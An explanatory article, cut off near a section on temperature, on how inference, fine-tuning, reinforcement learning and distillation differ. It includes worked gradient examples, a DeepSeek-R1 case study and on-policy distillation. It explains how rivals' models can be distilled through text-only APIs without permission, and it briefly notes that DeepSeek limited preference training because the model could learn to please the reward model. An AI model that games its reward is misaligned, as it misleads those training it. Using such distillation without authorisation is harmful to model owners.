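# Inference, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and what they mean for access to AI models and ownership of them

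## What it means to run, train, fine-tune and distil a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a model Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights.

Companies do several things with such models that people don't usually distinguish in everyday talk. They run finished models to answer customers' questions, train new ones from scratch, and adjust finished ones for particular jobs. They also train one model on the output of another, which is called distillation. A company can distil a rival's model without access to its weights, which is why a technique for making models smaller now comes up in contracts and in debates about national security. Who may do each of these things, and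 who owns the result, often depends on which operation is involved.

### Running a model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write z for the logits and q for the probabilities. With their "temperature", a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, at its usual value of 1, the function is

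qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising the logit of one token makes that token more likely and all the others less likely. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. It doesn't change the model's weights. When a user corrects a chatbot and gets a better answer, the correction has changed only the text that the model is continuing, and the next customer gets the same model as before. Examples in a prompt work the same way. Researchers call their effect in-context learning, which is a slightly misleading name because the model doesn't change and the effect disappears when the examples are removed. A provider may store conversations and train on them later, but that is a separate operation, and a contract can allow inference while forbidding training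 on the conversations.

The term "inference" also appears in US law. The legal definition of artificial intelligence, reproduced in the *Glossary* of NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, includes systems that "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

Most customers never hold a copy of the model they use. Their software sends text through an application programming interface (API) to the provider's computers, which send text back. Some APIs can also return other data, such as token probabilities, and some let the customer request changes to the model.

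### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training changes a model's weights. It begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Current models need trillions of words for this, mostly text that people wrote and developers collected from the internet, according to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). At each position in the text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

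The result is good at continuing text but rather bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book about the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, straight from pretraining, gave the right name and then continued with rambling text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same Llama model further, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

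Fine-tuning means any such further training of an already trained model. The term covers several quite different methods, as the catalogue of a company that sold it shows. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has offered fine-tuning of its own models through its API, and OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, describes the options:

- In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, the customer supplies prompts together with the answers that the model should learn to reproduce. A variant does the same with images in the prompts.
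- In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.
- In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the high-scoring ones. A grader is a model or program that scores another model's answers.

In the request that starts a fine-tuning job, OpenAI has a field for the method, and its possible values are "supervised", "dpo" and "reinforcement".

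"Supervised" comes from supervised learning, the general term for training on examples paired with the desired output. Pretraining also has a right answer for every prediction, but nobody has to write it separately because it is the next token in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI keeps the new weights and gives the customer a model ID, a name to put into later API requests. OpenAI updates the weights using a file of examples from the customer. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job needs at least 10 examples, and the company recommends starting with 50 good ones.

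OpenAI began to wind down its fine-tuning service in 2026. On 7 May it stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI gives 6 January 2027 as the next date in the closure. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. A company that had instead fine-tuned open weights, which are published for anyone to download, run and fine-tune under a licence, would still have its model on its own disks.

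Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers. The model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code or checks its arithmetic, or a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Using the second kind of grader is called RL from human feedback. Lambert explains that SFT trains the model towards one particular text, token by token, while RL from human feedback scores the whole response and can also show the model what to avoid.

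### One prediction, three training signals

The differences are easiest to see in the arithmetic of a single prediction. Suppose a model that is still learning, the student, has to continue the words "The capital of Australia is", and, for simplicity, that only three tokens can follow. The student gives Canberra a probability of 0.3, Sydney 0.6 and Melbourne 0.1, so it favours Sydney, a common wrong answer.

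**A label.** If the training data contain the right answer, the usual measure of the student's error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ

Here y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, so only the Canberra term remains. The loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and it would fall to zero if the student gave Canberra a probability of 1. For a longer answer, training averages the loss across all the tokens.

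To know which way to move, training needs the gradient, which tells how fast the loss would rise if each logit went up slightly. For cross-entropy this comes out very simply, as the probability minus the label. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) gives the formula for classifiers in general, and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) for the next token of a language model:

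∂L/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − yᵢ

For the student that makes (0.3 − 1, 0.6 − 0, 0.1 − 0), or (−0.7, 0.6, 0.1). The aim is a lower loss, so training subtracts the gradient. Canberra's logit goes up and the other two go down. (Strictly speaking training moves the weights, and the logits move as a consequence. The gradient on the logits is the error signal that the training program passes back through the network to work out how.)

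Pretraining and SFT both use this formula, but they differ in where the text comes from and how much of it counts toward the loss. In SFT, the loss usually covers only the tokens of the answer, not the prompt (*SODA*, 2026).

**A teacher's probabilities.** Now let there be a second, better model, the teacher, which gives Canberra 0.9, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. Distillation in the sense of Hinton and colleagues puts these probabilities, p, where the label was:

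L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The gradient is now qᵢ − pᵢ, which works out at (−0.6, 0.52, 0.08), and training subtracts it as before.

The numbers are similar to those for the label. But the push now disappears once the student's probabilities reach 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, whereas the label would keep pushing the probability of Canberra towards 1. The student also learns that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Melbourne. Hinton and colleagues thought that much of what a model has learned lies in the relative probabilities it gives to wrong answers. In their example, a good classifier will very rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot.

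"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, softened by a high temperature, it made 74. Changing the training target closed most of the gap without any new images.

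Lambert shows that the distillation loss equals the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the student cannot affect, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Lowering the loss therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher favoured Sydney as the capital of Australia, training would pull the student towards Sydney just as strongly as it would towards the correct answer.

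**A score.** In RL the student has to commit itself first. Say that it samples "Sydney", and that a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The basic rule for learning from this is the policy gradient, here in a one-step version of the form that Lambert gives:

∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ log q(a)]

J is the average reward, a is the answer that the student sampled, r is its reward, and E is the average over many samples. Subtracting the baseline b, a reference score, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. GRPO, the RL method that the Chinese company DeepSeek made well known, calculates b from a group of answers to the same prompt. This student is right 30 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.3, which we can use as b.

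For the sampled "Sydney", r − b is −0.3. The gradient of log q(Sydney) with respect to the logits is (−0.3, 0.4, −0.1), where the entry for Sydney is one minus its probability and each other entry is minus its own probability. Multiplying this gradient by −0.3 gives the update direction, (0.09, −0.12, 0.03).

Training adds this one. The label and the teacher each gave the gradient of a loss, which should go down, and the policy gradient belongs to a reward, which should go up. (Programmers tend to put a minus sign in front of the reward and call it a loss, so that the same software can handle all of them.)

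Sydney's logit falls, as it should, but Melbourne's rises along with Canberra's. The score showed only that "Sydney" was wrong, not which answer was right, so the formula raises the alternatives' logits in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Canberra's logit rises three times as much as Melbourne's only because the student had already assigned it three times the probability.

The update from the score is also small. If one step changed the logits by exactly these amounts, the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 0.30 to 0.59 with the label, to 0.55 with the teacher, and to 0.34 with the score for a wrong "Sydney".

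Averaged over many samples, RL does move the student toward the right answer. When the student happens to say "Canberra", the update is (0.49, −0.42, −0.07), and the average over everything it might say is (0.21, −0.18, −0.03). This average is the update from the label multiplied by 0.3, the student's chance of answering correctly. So with a right-or-wrong reward, the speed of learning depends on how often the student already succeeds. If it gave Canberra one chance in a thousand, the average update would be about a thousandth of the label's. Lambert makes a practical version of this point, that RL from human feedback needs a strong starting model to work well.

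A developer with a good grader but a weak model may wait a long time for the first correct attempt at a hard problem, whereas a stronger model can supply one immediately as a teacher. RL has the advantage when no teacher can solve the problem. Distillation trains a student to match its teacher, but RL can reinforce code that passes a program's checks, even if no existing model would have written it.

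### When only the teacher's text is available

The distillation formula needs the teacher's probabilities, which are computed from scores called logits. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most of the leading models do not expose their logits. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, states that the only option with a proprietary teacher is to train on its inputs and outputs. SODA names GPT-5 and Claude as examples of such teachers.

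When the teacher supplies only text, such as the answer "Canberra", the student's target is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the rest, and the loss turns back into ordinary cross-entropy. Van Duijn and colleagues state the general result that distillation from text alone reduces to SFT on the teacher's answers. The training program runs the same way whether a person or a rival's model wrote the file.

The Australian example suggests that hiding the probabilities doesn't protect most of what they contain. If the teacher is asked many times, and the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, it will answer "Canberra" 90 times in a hundred, "Sydney" 8 times and "Melbourne" twice. Training on "Sydney" gives a gradient of (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and on "Melbourne" (0.3, 0.6, −0.9). The average over all hundred answers is (−0.6, 0.52, 0.08), the same gradient that the full probabilities gave. The text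 carries the same signal with more noise, so recovering it takes more queries.

Long answers are harder, because the same opening almost never occurs twice. The student has to average across passages that are only similar, and it will miss a good deal if it is trained on a modest number of answers. The Hitchhiker's Guide lists the loss of "dark knowledge", the information in the relative probabilities of wrong answers, as the drawback of distilling through an API. It also labels the method "SFT-like", which seems right.

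A teacher model's written answers can train any student model, whatever tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) it uses. Lambert notes that methods that compare the two models' probabilities token by token often require a shared tokenizer, which models from different companies usually do not have.

### Why the names overlap

The same training can be both "fine-tuning" and "distillation", though people argue as if it had to be one or the other. "Fine-tuning" refers to when the training happens, which is after a model already exists. "Supervised" and "reinforcement" refer to the kind of signal the training uses, example answers for the first and scores for the second. "Distillation" means that the signal comes from another model.

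A single training run can fit several of these terms. OpenAI publishes a recipe under the heading "Distilling from a larger model", in which the developer refines a prompt until a large model such as GPT-4.1 answers well, saves the answers, keeps the ones that meet the standard, and fine-tunes a smaller model such as GPT-4.1 mini on them. This is distillation, supervised training and fine-tuning at once, as distillation on sampled text usually is.

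Distillation and fine-tuning overlap but are not the same, though. SFT on answers that people wrote is not distillation. *ALRA* (2026) presents a method for distilling during pretraining, when there is no finished student to fine-tune. A teacher can also take part in RL by grading the student's attempts, without writing any answers for the student to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists grading among the uses of a stronger model's outputs, along with writing training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, and cleaning errors out of other data. Developers can use these outputs in pretraining, SFT or RL without having the teacher's weights.

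Using a model to clean training data is a borderline case of distillation. If the model only removes bad examples from a human-written dataset, it influences what the student learns, but the student is never trained on its output. Whether to call this distillation is a matter of preference unless a contract or statute attaches legal consequences to the term.

The formulas for SFT and RL are not sharply distinct either. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two gradients in the same notation, and they differ mainly in that the RL gradient includes a reward and averages over the model's own answers. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT on a teacher's text as a kind of RL in which every token from the teacher gets a credit of 1, whether it was good or not. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies a common RL method until the reward is either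 0 or 1, and finds that the gradient then has the same form as in SFT, with the model training on those of its own answers that passed.

So it is more reliable to ask who wrote the text that a model trained on, and who judged it. In SFT on a teacher's answers, the teacher writes all of the text, whereas in RL with an automatic checker the student does, and no other model needs to be involved. On-policy distillation, now a common mixed case, has the student write and the teacher rate each token.

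"Distillation" here has the broad meaning of training one model, the student, on signals produced by another, the teacher. The glossary in Lambert's book separates a loose sense, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, from a strict sense, the method of Hinton and colleagues, which uses the teacher's probabilities in the loss. By the strict definition, nobody who only had a text API has distilled anything. It would be odd to rely heavily on that definition, since the loose sense is arguably the original one. KDFP traces the technique to 2006 work by Bucilua and colleagues, who used large models to generate data and trained smaller classifiers on it, and the matching of probabilities came later.

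### What access each operation needs

Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people tend to identify the knowledge in a trained model with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move into a model of a different shape. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, anyone who can observe enough of a model's inputs and outputs can train a second model, the student, to learn the mapping or some part of it. The student's weights will be different numbers in a different arrangement, and there may be far fewer of them. This bears on questions of ownership because distilling a model is technically quite unlike copying its file of weights, even where the resulting models behave alike.

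Researchers classify distillation methods by the access to the teacher model they require. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "white-box" for methods that need the teacher's token probabilities or internal states, and "black-box" for methods that use only its text. Token probabilities alone require an intermediate level of access, since a provider could return them through an API without releasing the weights. To get the internal states, a developer in practice has to run the teacher.

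Permission is a separate question from access. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. The Forum and CNAS both use "adversarial" for kinds of distillation they regard as a threat. The neutral term is unauthorised distillation, which the teacher's provider has not permitted. Authorised and unauthorised distillation use the same loss function and send mostly the same requests to the API. The Forum acknowledges that each method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

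The last column of the table below shows the minimum access each operation requires. Distillation has two entries because it involves two models, a teacher and a student. Access to the student is seldom a problem, because a developer can use its own model or download one with open weights.

| Operation | Whose weights change | Where the signal comes from | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Nobody's | No training signal | Text API |
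| Pretraining | The new model's | The next token of collected text | The new model's weights |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The tuned model's | Example answers, from people or from a model | Fine-tuning API |
| Reinforcement learning | The tuned model's | Scores for the model's own attempts | Fine-tuning API that accepts a grader |
| Distillation on text | The student's | Answers that the teacher wrote | Teacher: text API. Student: fine-tuning API |
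| Distillation with the teacher as grader | The student's | The teacher's scores for the student's attempts | Teacher: text API. Student: fine-tuning API that accepts a grader |
| Distillation on probabilities | The student's | The teacher's probabilities for each token | Teacher: token probabilities. Student: weights |
| Distillation on internal states | The student's | Numbers from inside the teacher as it runs | Teacher: weights. Student: weights |

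## DeepSeek-R1: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation in one project

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 under the permissive MIT licence, with a paper on how it trained the model. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length (a reasoning trace) before it answers. It is well behind the leading models of late 2026, but the paper is still worth studying because DeepSeek used SFT, RL and distillation in one project, and also tried RL and distillation separately on the same smaller model. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, with a long supplement that contains most of the useful detail.

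### Reinforcement learning without examples

DeepSeek started from its own pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped the usual next step, SFT, and went straight to RL because they suspected that examples of human reasoning would limit what the model tried. They called the result R1-Zero.

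The training questions had answers that a program could check. For maths, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran tests. The model could also get a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but nobody scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them automatically.

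The main test was AIME 2024, an American maths competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 per cent at the start of training to 77.9 per cent at the end, while human competitors average 37.8 per cent. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each one, which removes the luck of a single try but doesn't make the test any broader.)

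R1-Zero's reasoning also grew longer, and the model began to go back over its own steps. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common after step 8,000 of 10,400. DeepSeek treats this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and it credits the new limit with a jump in both length and score. Some of the late change may have come from the higher limit.

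### How GRPO scores an answer

RL methods differ in how they get the baseline they subtract from each score. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the score, and that model is usually about as large as the one being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the scores of a group of answers to the same question. GRPO needs less memory because it has no second model.

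If G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take four answers, of which only one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

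DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers per question. One right answer among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no signal. A model with a 15.6 per cent chance of answering a question correctly will produce at least one right answer in 16 about 93 per cent of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, it will do so less than 2 per cent of the time, and most of the computation is wasted.

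The advantages go into a larger formula, which training tries to maximise:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The "clip" stops the formula from rewarding very large changes to that probability. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which was an earlier copy of the same model. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty was light, and replaced the reference with the latest copy every 400 steps.

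GRPO's advantage over PPO seems to be mostly practical. On a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it once DeepSeek had tuned that setting.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at maths and unpleasant to read. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and it was weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages, which the supplement, DeepSeek-AI Team (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sets out in detail:

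1. **A small round of SFT.** R1-Zero answered thousands of questions. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable answers, had human annotators and its V3 model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. This gave a model called Dev1.
2. **RL on reasoning.** DeepSeek used GRPO again, with an added reward for staying in one language. This gave Dev2.
3. **A large round of SFT.** Dev2 answered a much larger set of questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like, partly from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. The total was 804,745. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on them, which gave Dev3.
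4. **RL on everything.** Programs checked the reasoning tasks as before, and trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could learn to please the reward model without getting better. This gave R1.

The scores after each stage show what each kind of training changed. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, Codeforces is a programming contest, IF-Eval measures whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval has another model judge the quality of open-ended answers.

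| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The small round of SFT made the model much better at following instructions but left it 19 points behind R1-Zero in maths. RL then recovered most of that gap. The last stage barely changed the maths score but raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. R1's score on the science questions stayed below R1-Zero's throughout.

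According to the DeepSeek-AI team, both rounds of SFT began from V3-Base, so stage 3 did not continue training Dev2. None of the weights that RL had adjusted in stage 2 went into Dev3. Any benefit Dev3 got from that RL came from training on Dev2's written answers, which is distillation inside one company. Dev3 even scored slightly higher than Dev2 in maths, probably in part because DeepSeek had removed the wrong answers before training.

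### Distillation and RL on the same model

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models on the same roughly 800,000 samples, without RL. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. The smallest scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o and 16.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was far behind both on the science questions.

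That left open whether RL would have worked just as well on a small model. To find out, DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights, for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science questions. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly on a single attempt:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
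| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SFT on DeepSeek's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On all four tests, the distilled model scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning, by 17 points in programming and more than 25 in competition maths (AIME). When each model's most common answer out of 64 was used on AIME, the distilled model still led by 83.3 to 60.0.

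Distillation was almost certainly cheaper too. In the RL run, the 32B model wrote more than five million answers, 16 for each of the 32 questions in every step. Distillation needed only two or three passes through 800,000 existing answers. DeepSeek's published costs don't cover either run, so the exact cost ratio is unknown, but the company says RL at this size needs "enormous computational power".

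Those figures don't include the cost of training the teacher. The DeepSeek-AI team put the training of R1-Zero and R1, including preparing the samples, at 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek spent about another $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A company that distils somebody else's model avoids nearly all of these costs, but has to pay for its queries.

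The 32B student may have come closer to its actual teacher than the table suggests. DeepSeek describes the samples as R1's, but its account of how it made them shows that the stage 2 model, Dev2, generated the reasoning answers. Dev2 scored 74.0 on AIME, and the student scored 72.6. The gap was wider on the science questions, 70.7 against 62.1, perhaps because those depend more on facts that a smaller model never stored.

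The experiment is weaker evidence about RL in general, because RL works better on models that already succeed fairly often. When DeepSeek tried RL early on with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve, whereas V3-Base gained 62 points. DeepSeek also didn't try RL after distillation, though it expected that to help substantially.

No student in the comparison beat R1, and the 32B student scored below it on every test. All the students learned from answers that a DeepSeek model could already produce, whereas R1-Zero improved through RL without a teacher's answers to copy. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more RL.

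### Whether R1 learned from other companies' models

Press reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI suspected R1 might itself be a copy, and US companies and officials have since made further accusations against DeepSeek. *Scientific American* reported that during the *Nature* review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

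The published statement is more qualified and concerns pretraining. The DeepSeek-AI team state that they pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote for training. They acknowledge that some of those web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have gained knowledge indirectly. They also say they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

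This means that "RL alone" slightly overstates RL's role in R1-Zero. DeepSeek explains that pretraining on so much maths and code, including many worked solutions, enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts, and RL could then select the good ones. If some of those solutions came from GPT-4, GPT-4 contributed to R1-Zero, though nobody can say how much.

It is much harder to argue that R1-Zero got its long reasoning from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024 and o1 came out that September. DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Both base models improved a great deal with RL, though neither could have seen o1's output in pretraining.

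Two outside researchers who spoke to Scientific American found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's training method probably didn't need them.

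The fine-tuning data are harder to judge. About 200,000 of the samples in stage 3 were unrelated to reasoning, and DeepSeek took some of them from V3's fine-tuning set, which the statement about web pages and e-books doesn't cover. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, credits DeepSeek for describing its synthetic data but finds that it has not fully explained where the data used between V3 and R1 came from. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* makes a similar complaint about opaque training data. So the evidence that R1's reasoning came from DeepSeek's own RL is fairly good, but the origin of its other abilities is still partly unknown.

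### On-policy distillation

SFT on a teacher's answers has a weakness with long texts, because the student learns only to continue passages that the teacher wrote. If it later makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it has to continue from a kind of passage that wasn't in its training data, and errors can accumulate. RL avoids this problem because the student trains on its own answers, but a right-or-wrong reward gives it only one score for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

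On-policy distillation combines the two. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training.) The student writes an answer, and the teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Training lowers a quantity called the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from an AI company that runs a training service, the formula is

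KL(π_θ ‖ π_teacher) = E[ log π_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…ₜ) − log π_teacher(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…ₜ) ]

where π_θ is the student, x₁…ₜ is the text so far, xₜ₊₁ is the next token, and E is the average over text that the student writes. In the older method of Hinton and colleagues the average runs over the teacher's probabilities instead, hence "reverse".

In the earlier example, the student gives Canberra 0.3, Sydney 0.6 and Melbourne 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. If the student writes "Sydney", the difference in the formula is log 0.6 − log 0.08, or about 2.01. Training uses the negative of this, −2.01, as the token's advantage. "Canberra" would get an advantage of about 1.10. Averaged over everything the student might write, the update to the three logits is (0.64, −0.58, −0.06), about three times the average update from a right-or-wrong score. In a long answer, every token gets its own advantage.

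Like RL, on-policy distillation works poorly on answers that the student hardly ever writes. If the student had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering "Canberra", the average push on Canberra's logit would fall to about 0.01. Thinking Machines therefore started with ordinary SFT on a teacher's answers, which can introduce things the student would never have written, and then switched to on-policy distillation.

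In one of the company's examples, a small model was asked how many whole ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan, and treated the question as plain arithmetic. A larger model, acting as teacher, scored each token and gave the heaviest penalties to those that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

For its main experiment, Thinking Machines took Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. The resulting model scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70 per cent. By that estimate, SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation, depending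 on whether suitable answers from a teacher already existed. The company extrapolated the two million from a trend, so the ratio is rough.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation directly with RL, and Thinking Machines reproduces its figures. The starting model scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6 per cent after 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent after 1,800 hours.

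In a further experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by RL for 70 steps and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. It interprets this to mean that most of the work in RL is searching for a strategy that works, and that a student can skip the search by learning from the finished model. This explanation also fits DeepSeek's 32B comparison.

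By 2026 on-policy distillation had become "a core technique" in the later stages of training, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 both use it. The same paper finds that higher scores alone don't make a model a good teacher. Its way of reasoning must also be compatible with the student's, and it must have abilities that the student did not already encounter in training. Thinking Machines had found something similar when an 8B model from the same family was a slightly better teacher for its 8B student than a 32B one.

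In this form the method needs the teacher's token probabilities for text that the student wrote, so a text-only API isn't enough.

On-policy distillation also makes distillation harder to define, because the student writes every token it trains on and an RL program updates it. GRPO already penalizes moving away from a reference model, and Thinking Machines points out that in RL software with such a penalty, replacing the reference with a teacher can be a one-line change. A contract or statute that defined distillation as supervised training on another model's answers could therefore fail to cover it. One that referred to training on another model's "outputs" would probably cover it, but only if token probabilities count as outputs.

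A very broad definition of distillation would include developers who do not copy anyone else's model. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a model acts as its own teacher after seeing the solution to a maths problem. Thinking Machines used an earlier version of a model to repair a later one. After it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 per cent. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher in on-policy distillation, which raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept what it had learned about the company.

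## How closely a student model comes to match its teacher

DeepSeek's comparison covered one company's own models on maths, code and science. Other researchers have trained students openly on many kinds of data and measured how much carried over. A simple way to express the result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

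In the digit test by Hinton and colleagues, distillation cut the small network's errors from 146 to 74. The teacher made 67 errors, so distillation closed 91 per cent of the original gap. With language models that share varies enormously, and a student can match its teacher almost perfectly in one respect while getting worse in another.

### Temperature and the missing 3s

Researchers got their best results by averaging the predictions of several networks, which Oriol Vinyals described to Quanta Magazine as "many models glued together", but running them all took a lot of computing power. In their 2015 work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted one network to behave like the whole group.

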